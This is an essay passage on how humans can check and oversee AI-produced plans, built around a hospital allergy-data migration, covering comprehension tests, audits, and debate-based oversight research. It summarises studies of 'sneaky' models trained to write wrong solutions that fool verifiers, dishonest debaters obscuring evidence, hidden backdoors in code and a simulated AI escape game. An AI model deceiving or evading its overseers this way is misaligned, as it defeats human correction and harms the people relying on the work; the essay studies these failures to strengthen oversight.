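This makes human approval nearly worthless only if reviewers make the same mistakes. Adding a second reviewer who was just as careful, but whose mistakes were unrelated to the administrator's, would reduce the 87% to about 4%, because both would have to approve a flawed plan. The engineer and the administrator may differ enough for this to help, but two administrators who had read the same summary probably would not.

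Shared flaws among the candidate plans, by contrast, help the overseer. The 87% depends on each new candidate having an independent chance of convincing her. If she always asks what happens to allergies that the program can't match, and insists on seeing the printout, every candidate with that flaw fails, however many the system tries. The system could still find a plan with a flaw she never asks about. But asking a few questions every time, with answers she can check, may protect patients better than reading each plan carefully.

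The pessimistic argument also depends on the harm being irreversible. Yudkowsky worries about situations in which people must succeed on the first attempt because a mistake would kill them. If the hospital can reverse its mistakes, an approved flaw still does damage, but the staff learn from it what to ask next time. Thirty days of access to the old database would be enough to recover from a failed switch-over, but would not help the patient who needs penicillin a year later. The hospital could change that cheaply by keeping the doctors' original text alongside the new codes for as long as it keeps the records.

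## How can understanding be tested instead of self-reported, and who requires it?

Asking the same few questions about every plan helps the administrator catch flaws, and the hospital could use similar questions to test her understanding. Before accepting her signature, someone would ask her what happens to an allergy that the program can't match, instead of asking whether she understands the plan. Psychologists and doctors have tried several tests of this kind. AI oversight researchers now want the people responsible for AI work to take such tests, and one group would halt the work of those who fail.

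### Four tests

| Test | What the administrator does | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining without notes | Closes the plan and says how the conversion works | Anything the plan itself left out |
| Predicting a failure | Says what happens to "pen. gives rash" | Failures that nobody thought to ask about |
| Finding a planted flaw | Reads a copy of the plan to which someone has added a mistake | Flaws unlike the planted one |
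| Summarising after a delay | Writes down the main points of each step the next day | Steps she remembers well but has misunderstood |

Predicting failures and finding flaws come closest to what the hospital needs, because an overseer who can do both protects patients even if she explains the plan badly. Researchers have mostly studied these tests separately, and on texts rather than plans, so any ranking of them is partly guesswork.

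A planted flaw gives the clearest result, since the tester knows what there is to find. But a reader who expects one will look harder than usual, and a reader who objects to everything will find it without understanding anything. The hospital could reduce both problems by giving her several plans, only some of them with a planted flaw, and counting how often she objects to a sound one. (Somebody also has to make sure that the faulty copy never reaches the people who run the migration.)

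Summarising after a delay, by contrast, mainly improves the administrator's judgement of her own understanding. Thiede and colleagues had adults read several texts, later write a few keywords capturing the essence of each, and then rate how well they had understood the texts. Their gamma, the measure of resolution, was about 0.70, compared with 0.27 without keywords, as Engelen, Camp and colleagues (2018) report in *Teachers’ monitoring of students’ text comprehension*. On the same assumptions as before, an administrator with a gamma of 0.70 would have about a 69% chance, instead of 39%, of giving her lowest rating to the one step she had misunderstood. Delayed summaries helped nearly as much in two other experiments, raising gamma from 0.28 to 0.60 and from 0.21 to 0.64.

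The usual explanation is that the delay makes memory a better guide to understanding. Just after reading, a reader still remembers the wording, and every step comes back easily. Later, she has to rely on how she understood the text, and a step that never made sense to her is harder to recall.

The effect is less reliable in children. De Bruin and colleagues found that writing keywords raised gamma to about 0.40 in sixth-graders. But when Engelen and colleagues used the same texts and questions with 255 Dutch sixth-graders, gamma averaged 0.10 whether the children wrote keywords, summaries or nothing. Each text had only five questions, so the scores are noisy, and children may find summaries too hard to write. The administrator is presumably more like the adults.

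Even if a delayed summary shows a reader which step of a plan to ask about, the reader may still be too confident overall. In *Does increasing social presence enhance the effectiveness of writing explanations?*, Jacob, Lachner and Scheiter (2021) had 137 university students read a text about research on laboratory mice. With the text out of sight, some explained it aloud to an imaginary student, some explained it in writing, and others recalled what they could. All then estimated how many questions they would get right, and every group guessed too high, by 9 to 17 percentage points. Explaining did not reduce the error compared with recalling.

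This doesn't contradict Thiede's result, which was about resolution. Jacob and colleagues measured calibration, and couldn't have measured resolution because they used a single text. Jacob and colleagues also cite an experiment by Fukaya in which people who explained five texts judged their understanding much more accurately than people who wrote keywords or only expected to explain. Explaining may sometimes help people judge themselves, but a hospital shouldn't assume that an administrator who has just explained the plan knows how well she understands it.

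The explanation is more useful to a listener. Students who mentioned more of the text's concepts when explaining it did better on the questions afterwards. The correlation was 0.45 for questions about what the text had stated and 0.34 for questions that required inference. But a listener needs to know what to listen for. When Engelen and colleagues gave teachers the children's keywords or summaries, without names, and asked how well each child had understood each text, the teachers' gamma averaged only 0.06. The engineer would probably learn more by asking the administrator about one particular allergy than by forming an impression from her summary.

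These tests don't replace teaching, so an administrator who discovers a gap in their understanding still needs someone to explain the conversion. Hausman and Kubik (2023), in *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts*, found that people who judged their understanding of five passages after a delay understood them no better a week later, even if they had tried to recall them.

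### Teach-back in medicine

Doctors and nurses already combine a test with an explanation, in a method called teach-back. The patient says in their own words what they have just heard, the clinician corrects any mistakes, and the patient tries again until they get it right.

Clinicians have reason not to rely on their impression of how well patients understood. *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) reports that 77% of the doctors in one study believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57% of the patients could state it correctly.

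Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, tested teach-back in the emergency department of a Dutch hospital. They first followed 239 patients who went home after the usual conversation with a doctor, and then 244 who also did teach-back with a nurse. A researcher asked each patient about the diagnosis, the treatment, the follow-up appointments and the symptoms that should bring them back to a doctor. The share of patients with a gap in their understanding of at least one of these topics was 49% after the usual conversation and 12% after teach-back. Teach-back added an average of 1 minute 39 seconds to a conversation of about three minutes.

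Rehearsal probably explains part of this improvement, because the nurse had asked about the same four topics just before the researcher did. Two to four days later, 34% of the teach-back patients had a gap, compared with 53% of the others. That is still a worthwhile difference, although the researchers did not assign patients to the groups at random. The result also suggests that the administrator should take her test shortly before the switch-over, not a month earlier when she first reads the plan.

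Patients did worst on the question about when to come back, which covers what to do if the treatment fails. Without teach-back, 41% of those whose doctor had discussed it had a gap. But doctors had not mentioned it to 37% of the patients, and the researchers skipped the question for them. Teach-back compares what a person understood with what somebody told them, so it can't reveal that an explanation left something out, such as the notes field.

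Talevski and colleagues found some benefit from teach-back in 19 of the 20 studies they reviewed, but rated only four of the 20 as high quality. In one study, teach-back improved what patients remembered immediately but not what they remembered two weeks later. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* found that knowledge and self-care improved more consistently than hospital readmission rates, which is unsurprising because patients can understand their instructions and still fall ill.

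Clinicians have also worked out how to check patients' understanding without embarrassing them. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* recommends that the surgeon begin by telling the patient that the aim is to check how well the two of them have communicated. The engineer could tell the administrator the same about the proposal. This would be partly true, because if every reader gets a question wrong, the document is probably unclear.

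### A short test for the migration

The hospital's test could last about fifteen minutes. The administrator would take it the day after reading the plan, without the document or an AI system. Before each answer, she would estimate her chance of being right, so the hospital learns how far to trust her confidence next time.

| Question | A good answer |
|---|---|
| What does the conversion do to an allergy that a doctor typed in their own words? | It looks for the phrase on a list and writes the matching code. Without a match, the entry goes into a notes field. |
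| A doctor once typed "pen. gives rash", which isn't on the list. What will the next doctor to prescribe penicillin see? | No warning, because the warning software reads only the codes. |
| The number of records loaded equals the number copied. What could still be wrong? | The contents of the records, including the allergies. |
| Someone proposes to test the drug warnings on fifty patients whose allergies all received codes. Is that a good test? | No. It leaves out the patients whose warnings could be missing. |
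| Ten days after the switch-over, the hospital wants to go back to the old database. What happens to everything doctors have entered since? | The plan doesn't say. She should ask before approving it. |

The fourth question contains the planted flaw. The last question tests whether she notices that the plan promises only a readable copy of the old database and whether she will admit that she doesn't know.

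An average score would be a poor way to mark this test. Someone who gets four questions right but misses the second, about penicillin, has missed the danger to patients, so the hospital should require a correct answer to that question before the switch-over. The engineer and a pharmacist should write the answers and check them by converting a copy of the records. If they took the answers from the AI system's proposal, any mistake in it would end up in the answer key.

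The test covers only failures that the engineer and the pharmacist thought of, so it suits an ordinary migration better than a novel plan.

### How much understanding is enough?

A test also needs a standard. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a minimum level of understanding that a person must keep in order to oversee work they have handed to AI. They call it the Cognitive Integrity Threshold and define it by three abilities. An overseer must be able to:

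- find errors behind plausible wording
- reconstruct the reasoning under time pressure when something goes wrong
- recognise when the work should stop and someone else should decide

Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. An administrator who would always call the engineer in an emergency, but can't tell a bad conversion from a good one, wouldn't know when to call him.

People can meet the threshold without being able to do the work themselves. A doctor, for instance, must be able to list possible diagnoses and notice contradictions, but needn't be able to diagnose patients without AI. Lin and colleagues would test people without AI assistance, by giving doctors patient charts with planted errors or asking programmers to diagnose a deliberately inserted bug.

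They also argue that oversight fails suddenly. While everything works, the AI makes up for what people no longer understand, and the loss becomes visible only when something unusual happens and nobody can work out why. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements of such a failure or threshold score for any job. An employer would have to decide how much understanding is enough, as the hospital did with the penicillin question.

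Lin and colleagues give more practical advice about people who fall short. The employer can redesign the work so that people understand more of it, narrow what it asks of the overseer, or give the responsibility to someone else. If the administrator can't learn enough about the conversion, the engineer could sign for that step and she could sign for the weekend. They object to the employer changing nothing and keeping the overseer as someone to blame.

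### How a comprehension audit works

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) turns the idea of a minimum into a procedure for companies that develop the most advanced AI. In a comprehension audit, independent examiners question the people responsible for a piece of work to test whether they understand it.

1. Auditors from outside the company spend months inside it and follow its projects. They select a contribution, such as a change to how a model is trained, either at random or because there are signs that nobody has looked at it closely.
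2. They study the code, documents and results without telling the people responsible.
3. They call a meeting at such short notice that people have no time to cram. If the meeting doesn't happen by the deadline, the company has to treat the contribution as if it had failed until it does.
4. For up to about ninety minutes, they ask how the contribution works, why people designed it that way and how it fails. The contributors may use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers.
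5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. At least one contributor must be able to answer each important question, and a single critical gap is enough for a failure. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field understands.
6. After a failure, the company may not release anything that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the auditors have verified that someone understands it. A team that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything and has to withdraw the releases affected.

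The team can appeal, but the halt stays in force meanwhile. The company is not allowed to punish individuals for failing, since people who feared for their jobs would have more reason to bluff.

An invented example in the paper shows why the auditors question people in person. A team has built a program that tries many versions of a model and passes the best one to other teams. The team explains the design well. Then an auditor asks what happens to a trial that stops early, and the team leader says the program excludes it. A colleague looks at the code and finds that the program actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the other trials, so an unfinished trial could come out on top. Nobody knows whether this has ever happened. The team fails, even though its code had passed every automatic check and a colleague had reviewed every change.

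In another invented case, an engineer gets a strange test result, runs the test again and reports only the second result. His reasons are poor, but he knows what he did and what he left unresolved, so he passes. A hospital that knew about the notes field and accepted the risk would also pass the audit. Someone else would have to judge whether the risk was acceptable.

Requiring only one person to be able to answer each question seems sensible for large projects, but it can miss problems that people would see only by combining what they know. Suppose the engineer knows that unmatched allergies go into the notes field, and the pharmacist knows that the warning software reads only codes. Each can answer questions about their own subject, but neither may realise that patients with those allergies will lose their warnings. An auditor would discover this only by asking a question that requires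 both facts.

### How many audits are needed?

Auditors can't examine everything, so Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits would probably reveal a widespread problem. Suppose a proportion p of all contributions would fail, and the auditors choose n of them at random. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a probability d of finding at least one failure, they need

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ d

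and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

If a quarter of contributions would fail, auditors need 17 audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one that fails, because ln 0.01 / ln 0.75 is just over 16.

This assumes that an audit always detects a lack of understanding. Some people will pass using general knowledge, and some auditors will ask the wrong questions. If an audit detects only a proportion s of the failures, p in the formula becomes s × p. Nobody has measured s, but the table shows the results if it is 60%.

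| Contributions that nobody understands well enough | Audits for a 99% chance, if audits never miss | Audits for a 99% chance, if they detect 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17 | 29 |
| 10% | 44 | 75 |
| 5% | 90 | 152 |

A run of passes is therefore weaker evidence than it may appear. If 17 audits find no failures and audits never miss one, the company can be 95% confident that at most about 16% of its contributions would fail. If audits detect only 60% of failures, that limit rises to about 27%.

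Finding one failure also leaves most of the others in place. In a company with 200 contributions, 50 of which nobody understands, 17 perfect audits would find about four. Most of the audits' benefit would have to be indirect, through alerting managers and giving everyone else a reason to read their code. Bodkin and colleagues expect the second effect, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's advice more carefully.

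No company has tried the scheme, and Bodkin and colleagues say the grading criteria need work. They propose a pilot of at least 22 audits without binding halts. They concede that if the pilot found few gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits had missed the problem. To find out, auditors could also examine some volunteers who had read only a summary of the code, without being told who they were. The proportion of these volunteers who passed would show how often an audit misses a lack of understanding.

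### Are people still reading the code?

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that human review is already declining. They analysed public code from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing pull requests from early 2024 with those from the nine months to June 2026. A pull request is a proposed change that a colleague can review before it becomes part of the program.

Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use, roughly the same share as before. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted projects by number of contributors instead of number of changes. For the 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk, the share reviewed by someone else fell from about half to below 30%, though the fall was smaller among projects that were active throughout.

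Reviewers' comments fell much further, from about four per thousand lines of code in early 2024 to about 1.8 by June 2026 on changes without detectable AI use and 1.4 on those with it. A manager who tracked only the share of changes reviewed would have missed this drop.

The decline could have happened even if reviewers were working as hard as before, because the typical regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code. If reviewers had written the same number of comments per contributor, comments per line would have fallen to about 35% of the earlier rate, which is close to what happened. But even with the same effort, reviewers would have given each line less attention. Comments are also only an indirect sign of understanding, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to say.

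The leading companies' private work may differ from public projects, but the evidence about it is mostly what employees say. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described a stage of AI adoption in which automatic reviews check the code and people step in only for exceptions, and he places Anthropic at that stage. These individual statements don't establish how common the practice is. Google says that AI generates 75% of its new code and that engineers approve it, but that doesn't show how closely they read it.

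### What the law requires

The best-known legal requirement is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems and developers to design those systems so that overseers can understand what they can and can't do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists other things overseers should be able to do under the Act, including watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, resist the temptation to rely on the system too much, and override it.

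These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. A tool that plans database migrations may not count as high-risk, in which case Article 14 wouldn't protect the hospital's patients even after those dates.

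Even where Article 14 applies, it concerns the overseer's understanding of the system, not of a particular plan. The administrator could know that the system sometimes overlooks unusual entries without realizing that it has done so here. Bodkin and colleagues add that the Act doesn't specify how much an overseer must understand.

Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules set out in detail what overseers must do but barely address whether they realistically can. People who supervise AI agents have to approve one step after another, often while doing their own work, and they eventually stop paying attention to what they are approving. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. They consider oversight effective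 if it makes harm less likely or less severe. On this view, a test score is only part of the evidence, because an administrator who knows exactly what will happen to the allergies still can't protect anyone without the authority to delay the switch-over.

The critics are right that a duty to understand has little force if nobody checks. The law could require a check, as it already does in some other industries. American regulators, for example, examine the operators of nuclear power stations before licensing them. Bodkin and colleagues point out that engineers understand the principles of those stations well, but not those of advanced AI. That difference matters less for a migration or a piece of ordinary code, which a person with the right training can understand. A required test could also become a formality. Lin and colleagues expect that people under time pressure will give stock answers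 to questions they see too often, so whoever sets the test would have to keep changing the examples.

Nothing requires the leading AI companies to test whether their staff understand their work. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to employees', but according to Bodkin and colleagues, neither promise includes such testing.

### What it would cost

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that their pilot of 22 audits would take the auditors about 1,000 hours and the company's staff about 150, or roughly 52 hours per audit in total. This excludes the time to train the auditors and give them access. If one contribution in ten would fail, the pilot would have a 90% chance of finding a failure. If audits detected only 60% of failures, reaching the same chance would require 38 audits and about 2,000 hours. This is a small expense for a large AI company, although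 few people are qualified to do the auditing.

The more serious objection is that being ready for an audit would take a lot of work. Any contribution might be audited, so people would have to understand all of them, and they use AI largely to avoid working through everything themselves. A company that complied might fall behind one that didn't. Bodkin and colleagues answer that governments could impose the same requirement on every company, and that leaders of AI companies have their own reasons to fear losing track of what they are building.

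Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what else could catch the errors. If AI reviewers found them more reliably than people do, much of the time people spent understanding the code would be wasted. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be good enough, and that people should stay in charge until somebody does. That argument is persuasive for work on the most powerful systems, where an undetected mistake could affect every later model, but less so for routine software that a company can easily repair.

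Testing would be much less of a burden for the hospital. Fifteen minutes of questions would hardly delay a migration that takes weeks to prepare. If the administrator can't say what happens to "pen. gives rash", the engineer can spend an afternoon explaining the conversion to her.

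## Can help from other AI systems close the gap?

An afternoon with the engineer helps only if he understands the conversion himself. Researchers have proposed using other AI systems to help the administrator judge plans that nobody at the hospital could explain. The proposals differ in what she would still have to understand herself.

| Method | What the AI systems do | What the administrator still has to judge |
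|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Split "Is this plan safe?" into small questions | Each small question, and whether the answers together settle the big one |
| Critique | Point out possible flaws | Whether each flaw is real and serious |
| Debate | Argue for and against a claim until they disagree about one narrow point | That point |
| Legibility training | Learn to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow | The whole solution, in a form that is easier to check |

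In one version of decomposition, described by Beth Barnes on the podcast AXRP (2021), developers train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then solves a larger problem by handing parts of it to this model, and the developers train a second model to imitate the two working together. They repeat this process, and after enough rounds the latest model should do what a huge team of such people would do. Nobody in that team needs to understand the whole plan, but somebody has to split it well. If the administrator gets separate questions about copying, coding and loading, but none about entries that receive no code, she can answer every question correctly and still approve the flawed plan.

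When another AI system critiques the plan, the administrator no longer has to think of the right question, but she may be unable to assess the criticism. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Three criticisms of one paper received the comment "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable." A criticism is more useful to the administrator if it comes with a test she can run.

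### A debate about one allergy

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an argument about a large change to a program narrows to which version of a library is installed, and the judge can look that up without reading the program.

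Two AI systems could have a similar argument about the migration. One claims that every drug warning will survive. The other objects that the patient whose entry reads "pen. gives rash" will lose the warning, because that entry gets no code. The first replies that the warning software also searches the notes field, and cites the manual. The second answers that the manual describes a newer version than the hospital's. The administrator then only has to check the version number or, better, prescribe penicillin to that patient in a test copy and see whether a warning appears.

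She didn't have to think of the allergy or understand the conversion. But if the warning appears, she has learned only that this objection fails. To conclude that the whole plan is safe, she also has to trust that the second system searched thoroughly for flaws, didn't miss the same ones as the first system, and chose its strongest objection. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman describes the hope that a person will end up fully understanding why each answer they rely on is correct, but the penicillin debate would give her much less understanding than that.

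### Do people judge debates well?

In the first experiments, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve people's accuracy on reading-comprehension questions, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their human debaters could read a text, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in a baseline called consultancy, where a single expert argued for one answer, which was correct in half of the cases.

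In the debates, 46% of errors came from mistakes by the honest debater, which should become rarer as experts become more skilled. In the consultancies, 52% came from the expert obscuring the evidence, which more skilled experts should do more often.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. People again judged more accurately with debate than with consultancy. Their confidence was also better calibrated with debate, though they tended to be less sure than they should have been.

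In both experiments, the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. This is closer to a dispute about what the hospital's database contains, which the AI systems can read and quote, than to a dispute about a novel design, where the systems' main advantage would be in reasoning.

Two later experiments also recorded what people believed beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease before and after 448 debates and 448 consultancies, in which the AI advisers cited sources. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), each person judged only one of ten cases about little-known scientific and technological developments, and the AI debaters had no privileged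 access to the answers. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

| Experiment | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 84% | 74% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The gain in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the people who read debates started below the 50% accuracy that guessing would give. If the debates had only made them abandon their first answers and guess at random, their accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points.

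Carro and colleagues also combined people's separate verdicts into group votes. Debate raised the groups' accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. Some of the same people also discussed the debate in groups after reading it, but their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it. The hospital could therefore have several people read the same debate and vote without discussing it. It couldn't safely leave the verdict to a weaker AI model, because debate made some of the models tested more accurate and others less.

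### Was their confidence better calibrated too?

Rahman and colleagues measured confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser. After consultancy, they would have scored better by saying 50% every time.

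The Brier score also improves when people are right more often. To separate this effect from that of better-judged confidence, one can compare the judges' scores with what they would have scored by always stating their group's actual accuracy. Even after debate, the judges would have done better by saying 70.1% every time, since they would have scored 0.701 × 0.299, or about 0.210, which is 0.021 better than their actual score. After consultancy, they would have scored 0.600 × 0.400, or 0.240, by saying 60% every time, which is 0.095 better. People's confidence was therefore much less misleading after debate than after consultancy, and not only because they were right more often.

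Carro and colleagues found that verdicts given after a debate were more likely to be right when the judge was highly confident. In a pooled sample, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident. If one reads the ratings as percentages, even these judges were overconfident. The result helps a hospital decide whom to believe, but because each person judged only one case, it can't show whether an individual administrator can tell her good verdicts from her bad ones.

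### When help deepens misplaced trust

A consultant who is wrong half the time is a weak baseline. A real system would usually be right, and the administrator would know its conclusion before she started checking. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in that position.

In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They answered alone, then questioned an AI model that they knew was right most of the time, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but copying the model's answers would have given them 75%. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They did better than the other half on questions the model got wrong, but not significantly better overall. They had become warier of the model, which was usually right, and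 their Brier scores were worse (0.376 compared with 0.329).

The second study gave people more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4 also gave half of them a list of things to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, and ten people who did the research without any AI help also averaged 73%. Subject experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would help a non-expert, which may be why the list didn't improve accuracy.

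The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. A $15 bonus for each correct answer, offered to later participants, didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The administrator could make the same mistake. After reading that the conversion is safe, she might confirm that the list of phrasings is long and that other hospitals use it, and feel more confident after each check, though neither fact concerns the entries missing from the list.

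Some of the added confidence may have been reasonable, because a wrong answer to a hard question can have real evidence in its favour. The study also had no comparison group that researched the same answers without knowing they came from an AI, so the size of the bias is uncertain. Whatever the reason, 20 minutes of checking can strengthen a false belief, which is a problem for oversight.

What the assistant shows people also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked whether AI-written sentences were true. On the 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker's confidence was lowest, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time, and those who saw only the fact-checker's search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time. People with this evidence did better than unaided people when the fact-checker's verdict was right, and no worse when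 it was wrong. Showing its reasoning and verdict as well raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong, so there was no reliable gain overall. Showing people a one-turn debate, with two opposing sets of arguments, didn't help either.

Jain and colleagues got their best result when the fact-checker decided the cases where its confidence was high and people who saw its quotations voted on the rest. This combination reached 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. But after people had improved with practice, the quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the full output with its confidence made their judgments worse. A hospital would therefore have to keep testing whether its assistant was still useful.

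Showing a verdict can also help. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant for American courts that gives recommendations and cites supporting documents (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). It reduced expert reviewers' errors by up to 62%, with the largest gains on legal requirements that call for long document searches. The reviewers knew what the law required and needed help finding the evidence in the files, whereas the administrator often wouldn't know what to look for. Even experts can miss an assistant's mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44% of the errors planted in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and objected to 10% of its correct assessments.

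### Training a system to be easy to check

Developers could also change how the planning system writes. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small verifier models to predict whether a solution was correct. They trained "helpful" models to write correct solutions that the verifiers would accept, and "sneaky" models to write incorrect solutions that the verifiers would also accept. As training continued, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky ones.

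So writing that suits a weaker checker can either reveal mistakes or hide them. Developers trained the helpful models by rewarding correct solutions, which is possible only if they can tell which solutions are correct. They may not be able to tell for a new kind of hospital plan, and would then be rewarding plans for being convincing, as in the experiments on training with human approval.

### Arguments too long to check

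Debate depends on the honest side being able to find the flaw in the dishonest side's argument. Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) tested debates between people and found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument whose fatal error is very hard to find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

Suppose a system divides the hospital's typed allergies into 200 groups and claims that the conversion handles each group correctly. Its opponent has good reason to think that at least one group fails, but can't tell which. Any group it challenges will probably turn out to be fine, and when the challenge fails, the administrator sides with the first system. The systems could try to spell out every step for her, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument detailed enough for people to judge may be too long even for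 an AI to produce.

The opponent does know something useful, however. If it gives each group a 99.5% chance of being handled correctly, and the groups fail independently, the chance that all 200 are correct is

0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, a protocol that lets the opponent of a claim win by estimating probabilities instead of locating a flaw. One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then has to pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If the prover can't locate an error in the estimates, it can't reliably win.

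Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computing. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. The argument from 200 groups is unstable, because lowering each probability from 100% to 99.5% lowers the overall probability from 100% to 37%, so even a truthful system would lose with it. That system would need overlapping evidence, such as many tests of the whole conversion, so that doubts about any one test hardly mattered.

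The proof assumes that the problem can be split repeatedly into smaller ones, ending in questions that human judgement answers correctly. It also assumes that the prover can find a stable argument. If there is none, the protocol rejects a true claim, which would cost the hospital a delay but wouldn't endanger patients. The assumption about human judgement is more worrying, given how often people in these experiments chose the wrong side. (The theorem itself needed correcting. An earlier version defined stability wrongly, and three of the authors later found and fixed the error.)

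### What happens as the gap widens?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often weaker AI systems would successfully oversee stronger ones. They had models play four games against each other and gave them Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91% of the time. They then used the trends in these ratings to predict how often oversight would succeed if the strongest system was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. The first overseer could supervise a slightly stronger system, which would then supervise the next, and so on up to the strongest.

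| Game | What the overseer has to do | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but its 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Random play would almost never succeed in the other three games. In all four, the predicted success rates fall as the gap grows.

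Encouragingly, more capable judges did better in debates, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. It is also unclear how far these percentages apply to people, since every player was an AI model and the deceptive ones were only following instructions to deceive.

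### What the overseer still has to know about herself

These methods can spare the administrator from judging how well she understands the whole plan, but she still has to judge whether she understands the question in front of her. If she realises that she can't tell whether the warning software reads the notes field, she can ask the debaters to narrow the question further, or call the engineer. But if she wrongly thinks she can tell, she ends the debate by giving her verdict.

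A hospital can test this narrower kind of self-knowledge fairly easily. It could give her thirty short disputes with known answers, ask how confident she is in each verdict, and calculate her calibration and resolution. Collecting the same evidence about whole migrations would take years.

The hospital can also rely less on her confidence. It could show her quotations and test results without the system's verdict, and collect several people's votes separately. Asking her to commit to an answer before she sees the system's is probably not enough, because the people in Recchia and colleagues' experiments did that too. Best of all, she could settle the dispute by testing whether the penicillin warning appears, since the result doesn't depend on how sure she feels. But some disputes can't be tested this way, for example when the harm would take years to appear. The decision then still depends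 on whether she notices that she can't judge the last question.

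## Can the AI tell the overseer what they have misunderstood?

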